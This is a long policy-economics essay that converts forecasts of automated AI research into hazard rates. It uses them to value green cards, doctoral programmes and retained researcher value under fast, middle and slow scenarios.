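Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each gain in ability has to speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next gain. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the process even if AI supplied unlimited labour.

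The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025 with data from four leading laboratories. Extra labour could replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for how large the newest AI models had become. METR found no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

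The most direct evidence against a rapid takeover comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so METR could be right about Anthropic even if he is right about the other two. His evidence is a good reason to expect a delay between high benchmark scores and an AI that can run a research project. It is weaker evidence of how long that delay will last, because it covers only a few months at two companies.

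### Converting a median into a hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that automation arrives in the coming year if it has not arrived yet. If the rate, h, stays constant, the chance that automation still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. At the median this chance is one half. Solving for h gives

h = 0.693 ÷ (years to the median)

and the chance of automation within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). A median seven years away, for instance, gives a hazard rate of 0.693 ÷ 7, or about 10 per cent a year. Strictly, h is a continuous rate, so the chance over one full year is slightly lower: 18 per cent when h is 20 per cent.

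The next table applies the formula to the published medians, counting from 1 December 2026. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the table uses the middle of that year. For the November forecast, it uses the end of 2027, the latest date consistent with what the group wrote. The rest of the analysis uses the fast, middle and slow cases, which are illustrative.

| Forecast or case | Event | Median | Hazard rate | Chance within six years |
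|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms human researchers | End of 2027 or earlier | At least 64% | At least 98% |
| Fast case | Automated AI researcher | Mid-2030 | 20% | 70% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI system | October 2032 | 12% | 51% |
| Middle case | Automated AI researcher | Late 2033 | 10% | 45% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI better at every task | 2047 | 3% | 18% |
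| Slow case | Automated AI researcher | About 2050 | 3% | 17% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | About 2057, without the condition | 2% | 13% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 1% | 5% |

The fast case is much slower than the newest AI Futures forecast. Anybody who accepts that forecast in full should use a rate of at least 64 per cent, and should expect almost nobody who begins a doctorate in 2027 to finish before AI can do the job. But policymakers have good reasons to use a lower rate. The forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown, concerns the leading company rather than the average employer, and relies heavily on one METR assessment, much of which is redacted.

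Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Most of the methods they tried gave dates in 2027, but those methods rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement adds less support than independent results would. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who takes fast timelines seriously, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half.

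The slow case also deserves weight. It is close to the survey medians for broader abilities, and it is consistent with AI systems continuing to improve on benchmarks without becoming able to do independent research.

The formula also applies to the routes compared earlier. Each figure below is the chance that automation arrives before the person produces their first useful work.

| Route and lag | Fast | Middle | Slow |
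|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 green card, most countries: up to 1 year | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| EB-2 with certification, most countries: up to 3 years | 45% | 26% | 9% |
| US doctorate, first job: 6 years | 70% | 45% | 17% |
| House bill, first graduates: 8 years | 80% | 55% | 21% |
| US undergraduate programme, first job as a PhD: 10 years | 86% | 63% | 26% |

In the fast case, even an ordinary EB-2 green card has nearly a 50% chance of coming too late to add any research before AI research is automated. The doctorate's odds look better if we count the experiments that students do from their second year on.

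### What a constant rate gets wrong

With a constant rate, automation is as likely next month as in any later month, provided it hasn't already happened. That is unrealistic for the first few months, because people still direct the research and AI companies would need time to hand it over to AI. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk to a green card that takes effect within months.

The hazard rate may fall over longer periods. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, estimated in August a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. His figures imply a hazard rate of about 27 per cent a year until 2030 and 14 per cent a year for the next five years. One reason for the drop is that AI companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and staff at the present speed. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project gave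 this slowdown as one reason for the long tail of late dates in its forecasts.

A constant yearly rate makes the late tail of the forecast too short. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one model published that May gave a median of 2029 for a superhuman coder and an 80 per cent range from 2026 to 2052. A constant rate with the same median would end the range at about 2038. A funder who relied on it would overlook the following 14 years, when human programmers might still be needed.

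Doubt about which case is right also makes the hazard rate fall over time. If a funder considers the fast, middle and slow cases equally likely, the chance of automation within six years is the average of 70, 45 and 17 per cent, or about 44 per cent. If six years then pass without automation, the probability of the fast case drops from a third to about 18 per cent, and the funder's average hazard rate falls from 11 to about 8 per cent a year. Averaging the three medians instead would understate the six-year chance, because it gives a date about 11 years away, which the formula converts to a six-year chance of only 31 per cent.

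A deliberate slowdown would change the rate more abruptly. A pause agreed in 2027 might cut it almost to zero for several years, and the rate could rise above its old level when the pause ends. These errors matter less when roughly comparing routes than when a decision depends on a few percentage points. If an investment looks good at 10 per cent and bad at 12, nobody knows whether it is worth making.

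### How far the forecasts have moved

A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2025 will probably finish in 2031. By the start of the student's second year, the AI Futures forecasts had moved later and then earlier, by more than a year each time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

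The largest change came in November, when Eli Lifland's median for an AI that surpasses human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 and now thought 2027 likely. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's.

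Other forecasters have had similar trouble over shorter periods. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reported that progress had been faster than the historical rate but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected at the time that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate was well above that.

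In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours. In March, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too cautious. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, though, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

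Forecasts from large surveys are no steadier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer.

Some apparent changes in forecasts are readers' mistakes. *AI 2027* described one detailed future, and Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates resembled Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median later changed. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers then exaggerated the delay by comparing the scenario's dates, which the group considered the most likely outcome, with the group's newer medians. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so a forecaster can publish both without changing their mind.

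Forecasters should revise their views when evidence arrives, and the November change followed the best outside evidence so far. But a university cannot start and stop a doctoral programme as quickly as forecasts change. If a three-year shift in a forecaster's median would reverse a funding decision, the funder should assume that such a shift will happen before the first student graduates. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to plan for several scenarios rather than optimise around one estimate.

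### Why a median is not a date

Half of a forecaster's probability lies after the median. In the fast case, the median falls in mid-2030, but there is still a 30 per cent chance that AI will not have taken over AI research when a student finishes a doctorate six years from now. A minister who treated the median as a fixed date would overlook this chance and conclude that the doctorate was worthless as training for AI research. Whether 30 per cent is enough to justify the programme depends on its cost and on how long the graduate could then expect to work.

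A median date can also make a plan look safer than it is. In the middle case the median is late 2033, but a student who finishes in December 2032, almost a year earlier, still has a 45 per cent chance of graduating into a field that AI has already taken over. In the slow case the median is about 2050, and the chance is still one in six.

The median is also the wrong number of years to use when calculating value. With a constant hazard rate, the average wait is 1 divided by the rate, which is 5 years in the fast case, 10 in the middle case and 33 in the slow case, compared with medians of 3.5, 7 and 23 years. The averages are longer because the few cases in which automated AI research arrives very late add many working years. A programme that trains people for forty-year careers gets much of its research value from those cases.

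## What a researcher is worth once AI can do research

Suppose a student finishes a doctorate in AI in 2032 and AI takes over AI research a year later. The graduate has more than thirty years of working life left, and whether the doctorate repays its cost depends largely on what those years produce. The retained value is the ratio of a researcher's yearly value once AI can do AI research to their yearly value before. It is 0 if the researcher's work becomes worthless, 1 if it is worth as much as before, and it could be higher than 1.

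Nobody can measure the retained value yet, so any estimate must rest on economic theory, tests of what AI cannot do now, and judgement. The estimate must be an average over the rest of a career, because a researcher might keep most of their value for two years and lose it in the third. A funder who has already allowed for slow deployment in the hazard rate should not raise the retained value for the same reason.

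### Three possible outcomes

A researcher's retained value would fall to nearly zero if AI could do every part of the job, computing power were cheap, employers did not mind that no person was involved, and researchers could not use their training elsewhere. People who can program and do statistics usually find other work, but an AI that can do AI research could probably do much of that work too.

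If computing power stayed expensive, a researcher's value could settle at a lower level without disappearing. Companies would reserve their chips for the most valuable research and keep some people on, at lower pay, to do the rest.

A researcher's value could even rise if some essential step still needed a person. Checking results is the step people usually suggest. A company with thousands of AI systems running experiments might pay a great deal for somebody who can tell which results to believe. This would help a 2032 graduate only if AI is bad at checking results, employers are willing to pay people to do it, and the graduate is good at it.

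### When computing power sets the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. AI eventually does all the kinds of work that growth depends on, including science, though people may still work alongside it. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely with people. In either case, employers will not pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. The most a worker can earn in the long run is therefore

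wage = A × c

where c is the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work the person can do, and A is the value of what the economy produces with one more unit of computing power.

The most a researcher could earn after automation depends on the price of the computing needed to reproduce their work. Suppose that takes eight AI chips running all year at $2 an hour each, which costs about $140,000. A researcher who earned $500,000 before automation could then earn at most 28 per cent of their old pay. Better software that halved the number of chips would reduce this to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many chips an automated AI researcher will need.

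Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, some of them could leave the AI economy and go on producing as they do now. This argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources, so it could fail if AI companies bid up the price of land or energy. Workers in a particular profession could also still lose pay. Before automation, people with a scarce skill can charge extra because nothing else can do the work. If better software suddenly lets AI do the last task that requires the skill, their pay drops at once. AI researchers could lose a lot this way, because much of their present pay comes from scarcity.

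The fall would be more gradual if AI companies knew how to automate research but lacked the chips to do it everywhere. Even then, each researcher would contribute a smaller share of the country's research. In Restrepo's model, a scientist is equivalent to a fixed amount of computing power. Once computers do most of the research, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts one scientist's share of the total to about a tenth of what it was. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI would then gain more from extra chips than from extra scientists.

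### When wages collapse and when they recover

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and assume that AI gradually becomes able to do more complex ones. Automation leaves people with fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment pushes wages up by providing more equipment for each person doing the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

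| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

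When wages collapse in this model, they fall to about 36 per cent of their starting level. With the paper's parameters, the wage equation gives a wage of about 1.40 at the start and 0.50 after the collapse. These figures are not a forecast, because Korinek and Suh chose the parameters for illustration and assumed that a worker and a unit of capital are equally good at any automated task.

The last scenario matters for training because wages collapse even though AI never learns to do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary for policymakers, also argues that wages can fall just because automation proceeds too quickly. A researcher who left the field while wages were low might not be able to return when demand recovered.

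In an extension of the model, automating research makes the whole economy so productive that wages rise again. But Korinek and Suh derive this for people who produce goods and services, and they assume that researchers cannot move into that work. This suggests the country would be richer, but it doesn't show that research training would keep its value.

Their version with unequal skills is less encouraging for researchers. Once AI passes a worker's skill level, that worker's training no longer earns anything extra, so the people who trained longest lose most. A shrinking group whose skills AI cannot match earns more and more. An average retained value of 0.3 could therefore mean that most people in the profession earn very little while a few earn more than ever.

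### When checking becomes scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more hopeful about experts. They argue that AI will do work faster than people can check it, which makes checking the scarce part of production. In their model,

cost of checking = w × t ÷ S

where w is the expert's pay, t is the time it takes for a mistake to show, and S is the expert's experience. More computing power makes it cheaper to have AI do a task, but it does not reduce t or increase S. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad choice of research direction may take years to become obvious. People who can recognise the bad choice early would be valuable.

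The formula also shows how this advantage could disappear. An expert with twice the experience halves the cost of checking if she charges the same rate, but raises it if she charges more than twice as much. If good experts become too expensive, companies may use AI's work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen wherever companies do not have to pay for the damage when AI fails. AI companies have some reason to check their own research, since a false result can waste an expensive training run, but they may do much less checking than the public would want.

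When experts correct AI's mistakes, they also produce the data that companies need to automate the checking and replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. They don't estimate how long the experts' advantage would last.

The bigger problem for a new PhD is getting experience. Catalini and colleagues assume that people become experts by combining formal education with practice, and that either is useless alone. AI is now taking over much of the routine work that gave beginners their practice. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. So experienced researchers could become more valuable while new graduates struggle to find a first job.

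Doctoral programmes are among the few places that pay beginners to run experiments, and if companies stop hiring junior researchers, universities may have to train most of the next generation of experts. This could be an argument for funding more doctorates. But students who leave the experiments to AI will not gain the experience that is supposed to make them valuable.

Universities may also teach the wrong skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) argues that AI is most useful for teaching the skills it is most likely to replace, such as routine programming. A university that looks only at how well its students are learning could therefore move teaching time towards skills that are losing their value. Peterson tested the first claim by asking 20 educators how much AI would help teach various skills and comparing their answers with an AI-generated ranking of how replaceable each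 skill was. The correlation across 90 skills was 0.38. The survey is too small to show how universities will behave, but a doctorate that AI tools have made shorter does face this risk.

### What AI still gets wrong in research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of AI on open-ended research. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Because neither paper was public, the AI could not look up the answers.

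For each question, an AI agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one of its papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. They did worse when an idea failed. In the study of personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and spent much of the remaining time writing a paper claiming that no solution existed. When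 AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes, and it used up its budget in just over two days.

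Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They disclosed this and released much of their material for others to check. They could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

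A test that did include Fable 5 found a similar weakness. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. It estimated that other experienced researchers would choose correctly 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, and none of the other models did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance, though it rose with more computing, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting.

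The human result should also be treated with caution, because the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before Baig and colleagues let them discuss the proposals and selected the judgements they were most confident about. If experts agree so rarely about which research is promising, employers may find it hard to tell whose judgement is worth paying for.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, although METR's assessment of Anthropic found a similar limit. A funder should not estimate how much value researchers will keep based only on people being better at open-ended research today, because an automated AI researcher would by definition have overcome these weaknesses.

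The weaknesses would still matter if companies automated most AI research without fixing them. That could happen if progress depends mainly on raising measurable scores, which AI is already good at. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If open-ended work is a small but necessary part, the people who can do it would remain valuable after AI had taken over the rest.

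### Researchers in other fields

Most people who receive green cards or doctorates don't do AI research. Computer science accounts for about one in twenty American doctorates, and AI is one part of computer science. EB-2 green cards also go to doctors, civil engineers and others whose work automated AI research would not directly replace.

A chemist could lose part of her job when AI can plan experiments and analyse the results, but somebody still has to run the laboratory until robots can do that cheaply. Companies will also need time to test AI's ideas in the physical world. If AI proposes many more materials or drugs, people who can test them may become more valuable for some years, though automated AI research could shorten that period by speeding up progress in robotics and in AI for chemistry. The value an AI researcher retains is a poor guide to the value other skilled immigrants will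 retain, but their work may also be automated.

### What immigrants have contributed so far

Immigrants have produced a disproportionate share of American patents. *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) linked patents to partial Social Security numbers to estimate which inventors had arrived in the country as adults. These immigrants made up 16 per cent of inventors and produced 23 per cent of patents.

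The economists then studied inventors who died unexpectedly early. When an immigrant died, their American-born collaborators became much less productive. The effect was far weaker when an American-born inventor died. Including this influence, the economists credited immigrants with 36 per cent of innovation, about two-thirds of it through their collaborators.

Immigrants were also about 80 per cent more likely to found a company than people born in the United States, according to *Immigration and Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Relative to their numbers, they founded more companies of every size, including the largest.

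These studies describe an economy in which research needed people. Most of the effect that Bernstein et al. found came from immigrants making their colleagues more productive. If AI replaces both immigrants and their colleagues, the immigrants who remain will have fewer people to make more productive. Patent counts may not reveal the change, because American law recognises only people as inventors, and patents would still name people after AI had begun to do most of the inventing.

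The evidence on companies may remain more relevant once AI can do research. Founders have to find customers, raise money and take risks, and AI could let them do this with fewer employees. But Azoulay and colleagues studied immigrant founders of all kinds, including people who opened restaurants and building firms, so their results do not show that an AI researcher who lost a research job would become a successful founder. Both studies also measure immigrants' average contribution, not what an extra green card adds.

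### Value to the person, the employer and the country

The researcher's main economic loss is in wages. A green card would still have its personal benefits, which might be worth more to somebody who has just lost a job.

An employer gains from a researcher only if the work is worth more than it pays them. If checking AI's work becomes the bottleneck, researchers could demand higher wages and take most of the benefit. If AI can do the whole job, their pay might fall far enough that a company short of chips still gains by employing them.

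The country also collects income tax from researchers, and because tax rates rise with income, a researcher whose salary halves will usually pay less than half as much tax. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, and a government could tax them whether or not any particular researcher lived in the country.

Security work could hold its value for longer, because governments may want trusted people to check AI systems that handle secrets. But American security clearances normally require citizenship, and most green card holders have to wait five years before they can apply to become citizens. Someone who receives a green card in 2027 might not be able to do this work until 2032 or later.

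The benefit of keeping a researcher from working for a rival ends at a different time from the other benefits. Suppose American companies automate AI research in 2030 and Chinese companies do so in 2033. For those three years, an AI researcher might be worth little to an American company but a great deal to a Chinese one, especially if the researcher knew how the American system worked. Once both countries had automated AI research, this benefit would mostly disappear. A government that wants to deny talent to China should therefore estimate when China will automate AI research, as well as when the United States will.

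### A range to use

The table gives illustrative probabilities for what happens to someone who has recently finished a doctorate in AI, once AI can do AI research. They are judgements informed by the models and tests above.

| Outcome | Probability | Retained value |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to nearly zero | 45% | 0.05 |
| Settles at a lower level | 45% | 0.35 |
| Rises because people are the bottleneck | 10% | 1.20 |

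The average is 0.30, and 0.1 to 0.5 is a reasonable range. It is about 0.1 if a rise is ruled out and near-total loss has an 80 per cent chance, and about 0.5 if each has a 25 per cent chance. The small chance of a rise has a large effect because moving ten percentage points of probability from the first row to the last adds more than 0.1 to the average.

An experienced researcher belongs towards the top of the range, because Catalini and colleagues expect experience to be scarce. The figures include wages and the wider economic benefits of research, but not the personal value of a settled home or the value of denying talent to a rival.

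For researchers in other fields, 0.5 to 0.9 is more reasonable, with 0.7 as a working figure, because automating AI research would not immediately automate their jobs. If one in twenty members of a group does AI research, the group's average is 0.68. A legislator considering green cards for scientists in general should use a figure close to that, and keep 0.3 for programmes that train people only for AI research.

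## Working out whether an investment pays

In the middle case, where the hazard rate is 10 per cent a year, persuading a working AI researcher to stay in the country is worth about two and a half times as much as enrolling a doctoral student who will become equally good. The whole difference comes from the six years the student needs to finish. The calculation is short, and changing its inputs shows which assumptions a decision depends on.

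### The basic formula

Let v be the value of one year of the researcher's work to whoever is deciding. For a government, v should leave out what the country pays the researcher and what the same person would have contributed in another job.

A year of work t years from now is worth less than v today, for three reasons. People value later benefits less than immediate ones, so the decider discounts them at a yearly rate r. The researcher may have left the country or the field by then, and a is the yearly rate at which people leave. AI may also have taken over the work, which happens at the hazard rate h. If all three rates are constant and independent of each other, that year of work is worth

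v × e^(−(r+a+h)t)

Useful work starts only after the lag, L. Adding up all the years from L onwards gives the present value:

V = v × e^(−(r+a+h)L) ÷ (r + a + h)

In the middle case, with r at 3 per cent and a at 2 per cent, the three rates sum to 0.15. A doctorate has a six-year lag, which leaves e^(−0.9), or 41 per cent, of the value. Dividing 0.41 by 0.15 gives 2.7, so funding the doctorate is worth 2.7 years of a researcher's work, before subtracting its cost.

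The table repeats the calculation for other lags and hazard rates, assuming that a researcher's work is worth nothing after automation. All the figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rates.

| Investment | Lag | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a working researcher | None | 4.0v | 6.7v | 12.5v |
| Doctorate | 6 years | 0.9v | 2.7v | 7.7v |
| Undergraduate programme leading to a PhD | 10 years | 0.3v | 1.5v | 5.6v |

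With no risk of automation, the doctorate would be worth 14.8v, so even the slow case removes about half its value. The table also slightly overstates the doctorate's value, because new PhDs take a couple of years to reach full productivity. If useful work began only after eight years, the doctorate would be worth 2.0v in the middle case.

By the same formula, cutting a year from a six-year doctorate, as the House bill intends, raises its value by 28 per cent in the fast case, 16 per cent in the middle case and 8 per cent in the slow case. The absolute gain is largest in the slow case, at about 0.64v compared with 0.25v in the fast case, because a doctorate is worth very little in the fast case to begin with.

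### Adding work done after automation and during training

Let k be the retained value, the share of v that survives automation. A researcher then produces kv a year whether or not AI has taken over, and the remaining (1 − k)v only until it does. The present value becomes

V = kv × e^(−(r+a)L) ÷ (r + a) + (1 − k)v × e^(−(r+a+h)L) ÷ (r + a + h)

The hazard rate does not appear in the left-hand term, so the more value researchers keep, the less the timeline matters. Research done during training also has value. The last row of the next table is based on a guess that a doctoral student, from the second year on, produces 40 per cent as much as a graduate.

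| Doctorate with a six-year lag | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing retained | 0.9v | 2.7v | 7.7v |
| 10% retained | 2.3v | 3.9v | 8.4v |
| 30% retained | 5.1v | 6.3v | 9.9v |
| 50% retained | 7.9v | 8.8v | 11.3v |
| 70% retained (other fields) | 10.6v | 11.2v | 12.7v |
| 30% retained, plus research as a student | 6.2v | 7.7v | 11.4v |

If researchers retain none of their value after automation, the doctorate is worth almost nine times as much in the slow case as in the fast case. If they retain 30 per cent, it is worth about twice as much. A funder who debates timelines but assumes that researchers become worthless is overlooking the share they retain, k, which matters more than the timeline, at least if automation comes soon. In the fast case, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 more than triples the value of the doctorate.

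Student research makes the most difference when nothing is retained. It then doubles the doctorate's value in the fast case, from 0.9v to 1.8v, because much of that research happens before automation. In the slow case it raises the value by only a fifth.

The formula has no retirement date, so it overstates the retained part. If everyone retired after 35 years of work, the figures for 30 per cent retained would fall to 4.3v, 5.6v and 8.8v.

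The calculation also holds v steady until automation, though AI that does part of a job can make the person doing the rest more valuable. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the example of American radiologists. Their numbers have risen, and they earn around $500,000 a year, although AI reads images well. Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, says radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images. If AI assistance raised v by 5 per cent a year until automation, the doctorate in the middle case would be worth 5.5v with nothing retained, about double the figure in the table. New graduates might gain less, since AI assistance has so far helped experienced people more.

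### Comparing the value with the cost

The Energy Department's fellowship costs about $1 million per fellow and is meant to finish in four years. Dividing the cost by the present value gives the yearly value each fellow must produce for the programme to break even. If none of that value survives automation, the figure is about $680,000 in the fast case, $270,000 in the middle case and $110,000 in the slow case. If 30 per cent survives, it is about $170,000, $130,000 and $90,000. An official who believes that a good researcher adds $200,000 a year to the country beyond their pay could therefore support the fellowship in all three cases only if they also believe that a fair part of that value survives automation.

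These thresholds are based on a yearly loss of 2 per cent, which leaves 89 of every 100 students after six years. But the completion and stay rates described earlier imply that about 44 of every 100 foreign students finish and remain in the country. A government that counts only those graduates should roughly halve the value of each doctoral place it funds for foreign students. Halving would undervalue the places if many of the students who drop out join American AI companies.

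The calculation for green cards needs a similar correction, because most recipients would have stayed anyway. Suppose that one new green card in five keeps a researcher who would otherwise have left, that the benefit starts at once, and that none of it remains after automation. Suppose also that a government funds doctorates for foreign students who would not otherwise have come.

| Value per green card or place | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
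|---|---|---|---|
| Green card, one in five decisive | 0.8v | 1.3v | 2.5v |
| Doctoral place, 44% finish and stay | 0.4v | 1.3v | 3.8v |

The green card does better in the fast case, the doctorate does better in the slow case, and the two are equal in the middle case. A green card costs the government far less, so it would still usually be the better use of money. But retention's large advantage in the first table shrinks once the government counts only the people whose decisions it changes. A funder would learn more by finding out how many recipients would have left without a green card than by refining the hazard rate by a few percentage points.

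### Why uncertainty helps slow investments

If a funder thinks the fast and slow cases are equally likely, the correct method is to work out the doctorate's value in each case and average the two. The doctorate is worth 0.9v in the fast case and 7.7v in the slow one, so the average is 4.3v. The obvious shortcut, averaging the hazard rates and putting the resulting 11.5 per cent into the formula, gives 2.3v, little more than half the correct value.

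Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explained the general principle while considering projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries and whose value depends on interest rates nobody can predict. He showed that one should average the discount factor, which is what a dollar in a given future year is worth today, rather than the interest rate. Scenarios with high rates hardly affect this average because distant dollars are worth almost nothing in them. The appropriate rate therefore gets closer to the lowest possible rate as one looks further ahead.

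A hazard rate shrinks future value in the same way as an interest rate, so the result applies to hazard rates too. If the fast and slow cases are equally likely at the start, the combined hazard rate falls from 11.5 per cent at first to 7.5 per cent after six years and 3.5 per cent after twenty.

Investments with longer lags gain more from averaging correctly:

| Investment | Average of the fast and slow values | Value at the average hazard rate |
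|---|---|---|
| Keeping a working researcher | 8.3v | 6.1v |
| Doctorate | 4.3v | 2.3v |
| Undergraduate programme leading to a PhD | 3.0v | 1.2v |

Averaging the expected waits gives an error in the other direction. The mean wait is 5 years in the fast case and 33 in the slow case, and using their average of 19 years would make the doctorate worth 5.3v. A funder with several scenarios should calculate the value separately for each and combine only the results.

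About 90 per cent of the doctorate's 4.3v comes from the slow case. Somebody who gives the fast case a probability of 80 per cent and the slow case 20 per cent should still value the doctorate at 2.3v, with two-thirds of that coming from the slow case. If they instead give 90 per cent to the newest AI Futures forecast, with its hazard rate of 64 per cent, and 10 per cent to the slow case, the value is 0.8v, almost all of it from the slow case. They can therefore think the forecast is very probably right and still find a cheap doctorate worth funding.

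Weitzman concluded that planners should design a long-term project mainly for the scenario with the lowest discount rate, because that scenario accounts for most of the project's value. For a doctoral programme, that means teaching what a researcher would need in the 2040s if AI progress had been slow. A course built around the AI tools of 2027 would prepare students for the years that contribute least to its value.

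The principle relies on Weitzman's assumption that a project's payoff does not depend on which scenario occurs. That may not hold for research, because work on making AI safe could be worth far more per year if powerful AI is close. The two cases would contribute equally to the doctorate's value only if a year of research were worth nearly nine times as much in the fast case as in the slow one. Some people working on AI safety would find that ratio plausible, but it is hard to defend for research in general. The method of averaging also matters less if researchers keep some of their value after automation. If they keep 30 per cent, the correct average is 7.5v and the shortcut gives 6.0v.

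### Should a student start a doctorate?

People who want to work on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, have argued about this question for years. Many of them expect AI to automate research soon, and they judge a career more by its influence on the world than by its pay. Their arguments also apply to students who judge a career by income or satisfaction instead.

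Suppose a student could start useful work now or do a six-year doctorate first. For the doctorate to be worthwhile, their work afterwards would have to be some number of times more valuable than the work they would otherwise be doing by then. The next table uses the formula to calculate that number, assuming nothing is retained after automation. The right-hand column also assumes that, from the second year on, doctoral students do half as much useful research as they would in a job.

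| Case | Ignoring research as a student | Counting research as a student |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Middle | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Slow | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Even chance of fast and slow | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

An adviser at 80,000 Hours, speaking personally, made a similar calculation in early 2023. The median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question was then July 2027, with a 41 per cent chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9 per cent chance that a qualifying system already existed. Excluding that last possibility, the adviser calculated that a six-year delay would preserve 45 per cent of a career's value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the work slightly more than twice as valuable.

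The adviser mainly argued that the match between a student and a particular doctorate could easily matter more than that. Supervisors differ in how much guidance they give, groups differ in how closely people work together, and some careers require a PhD. The adviser also considered a doctorate closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school. So students should spend their time working out whether a specific place suits them, and give little weight to median forecasts.

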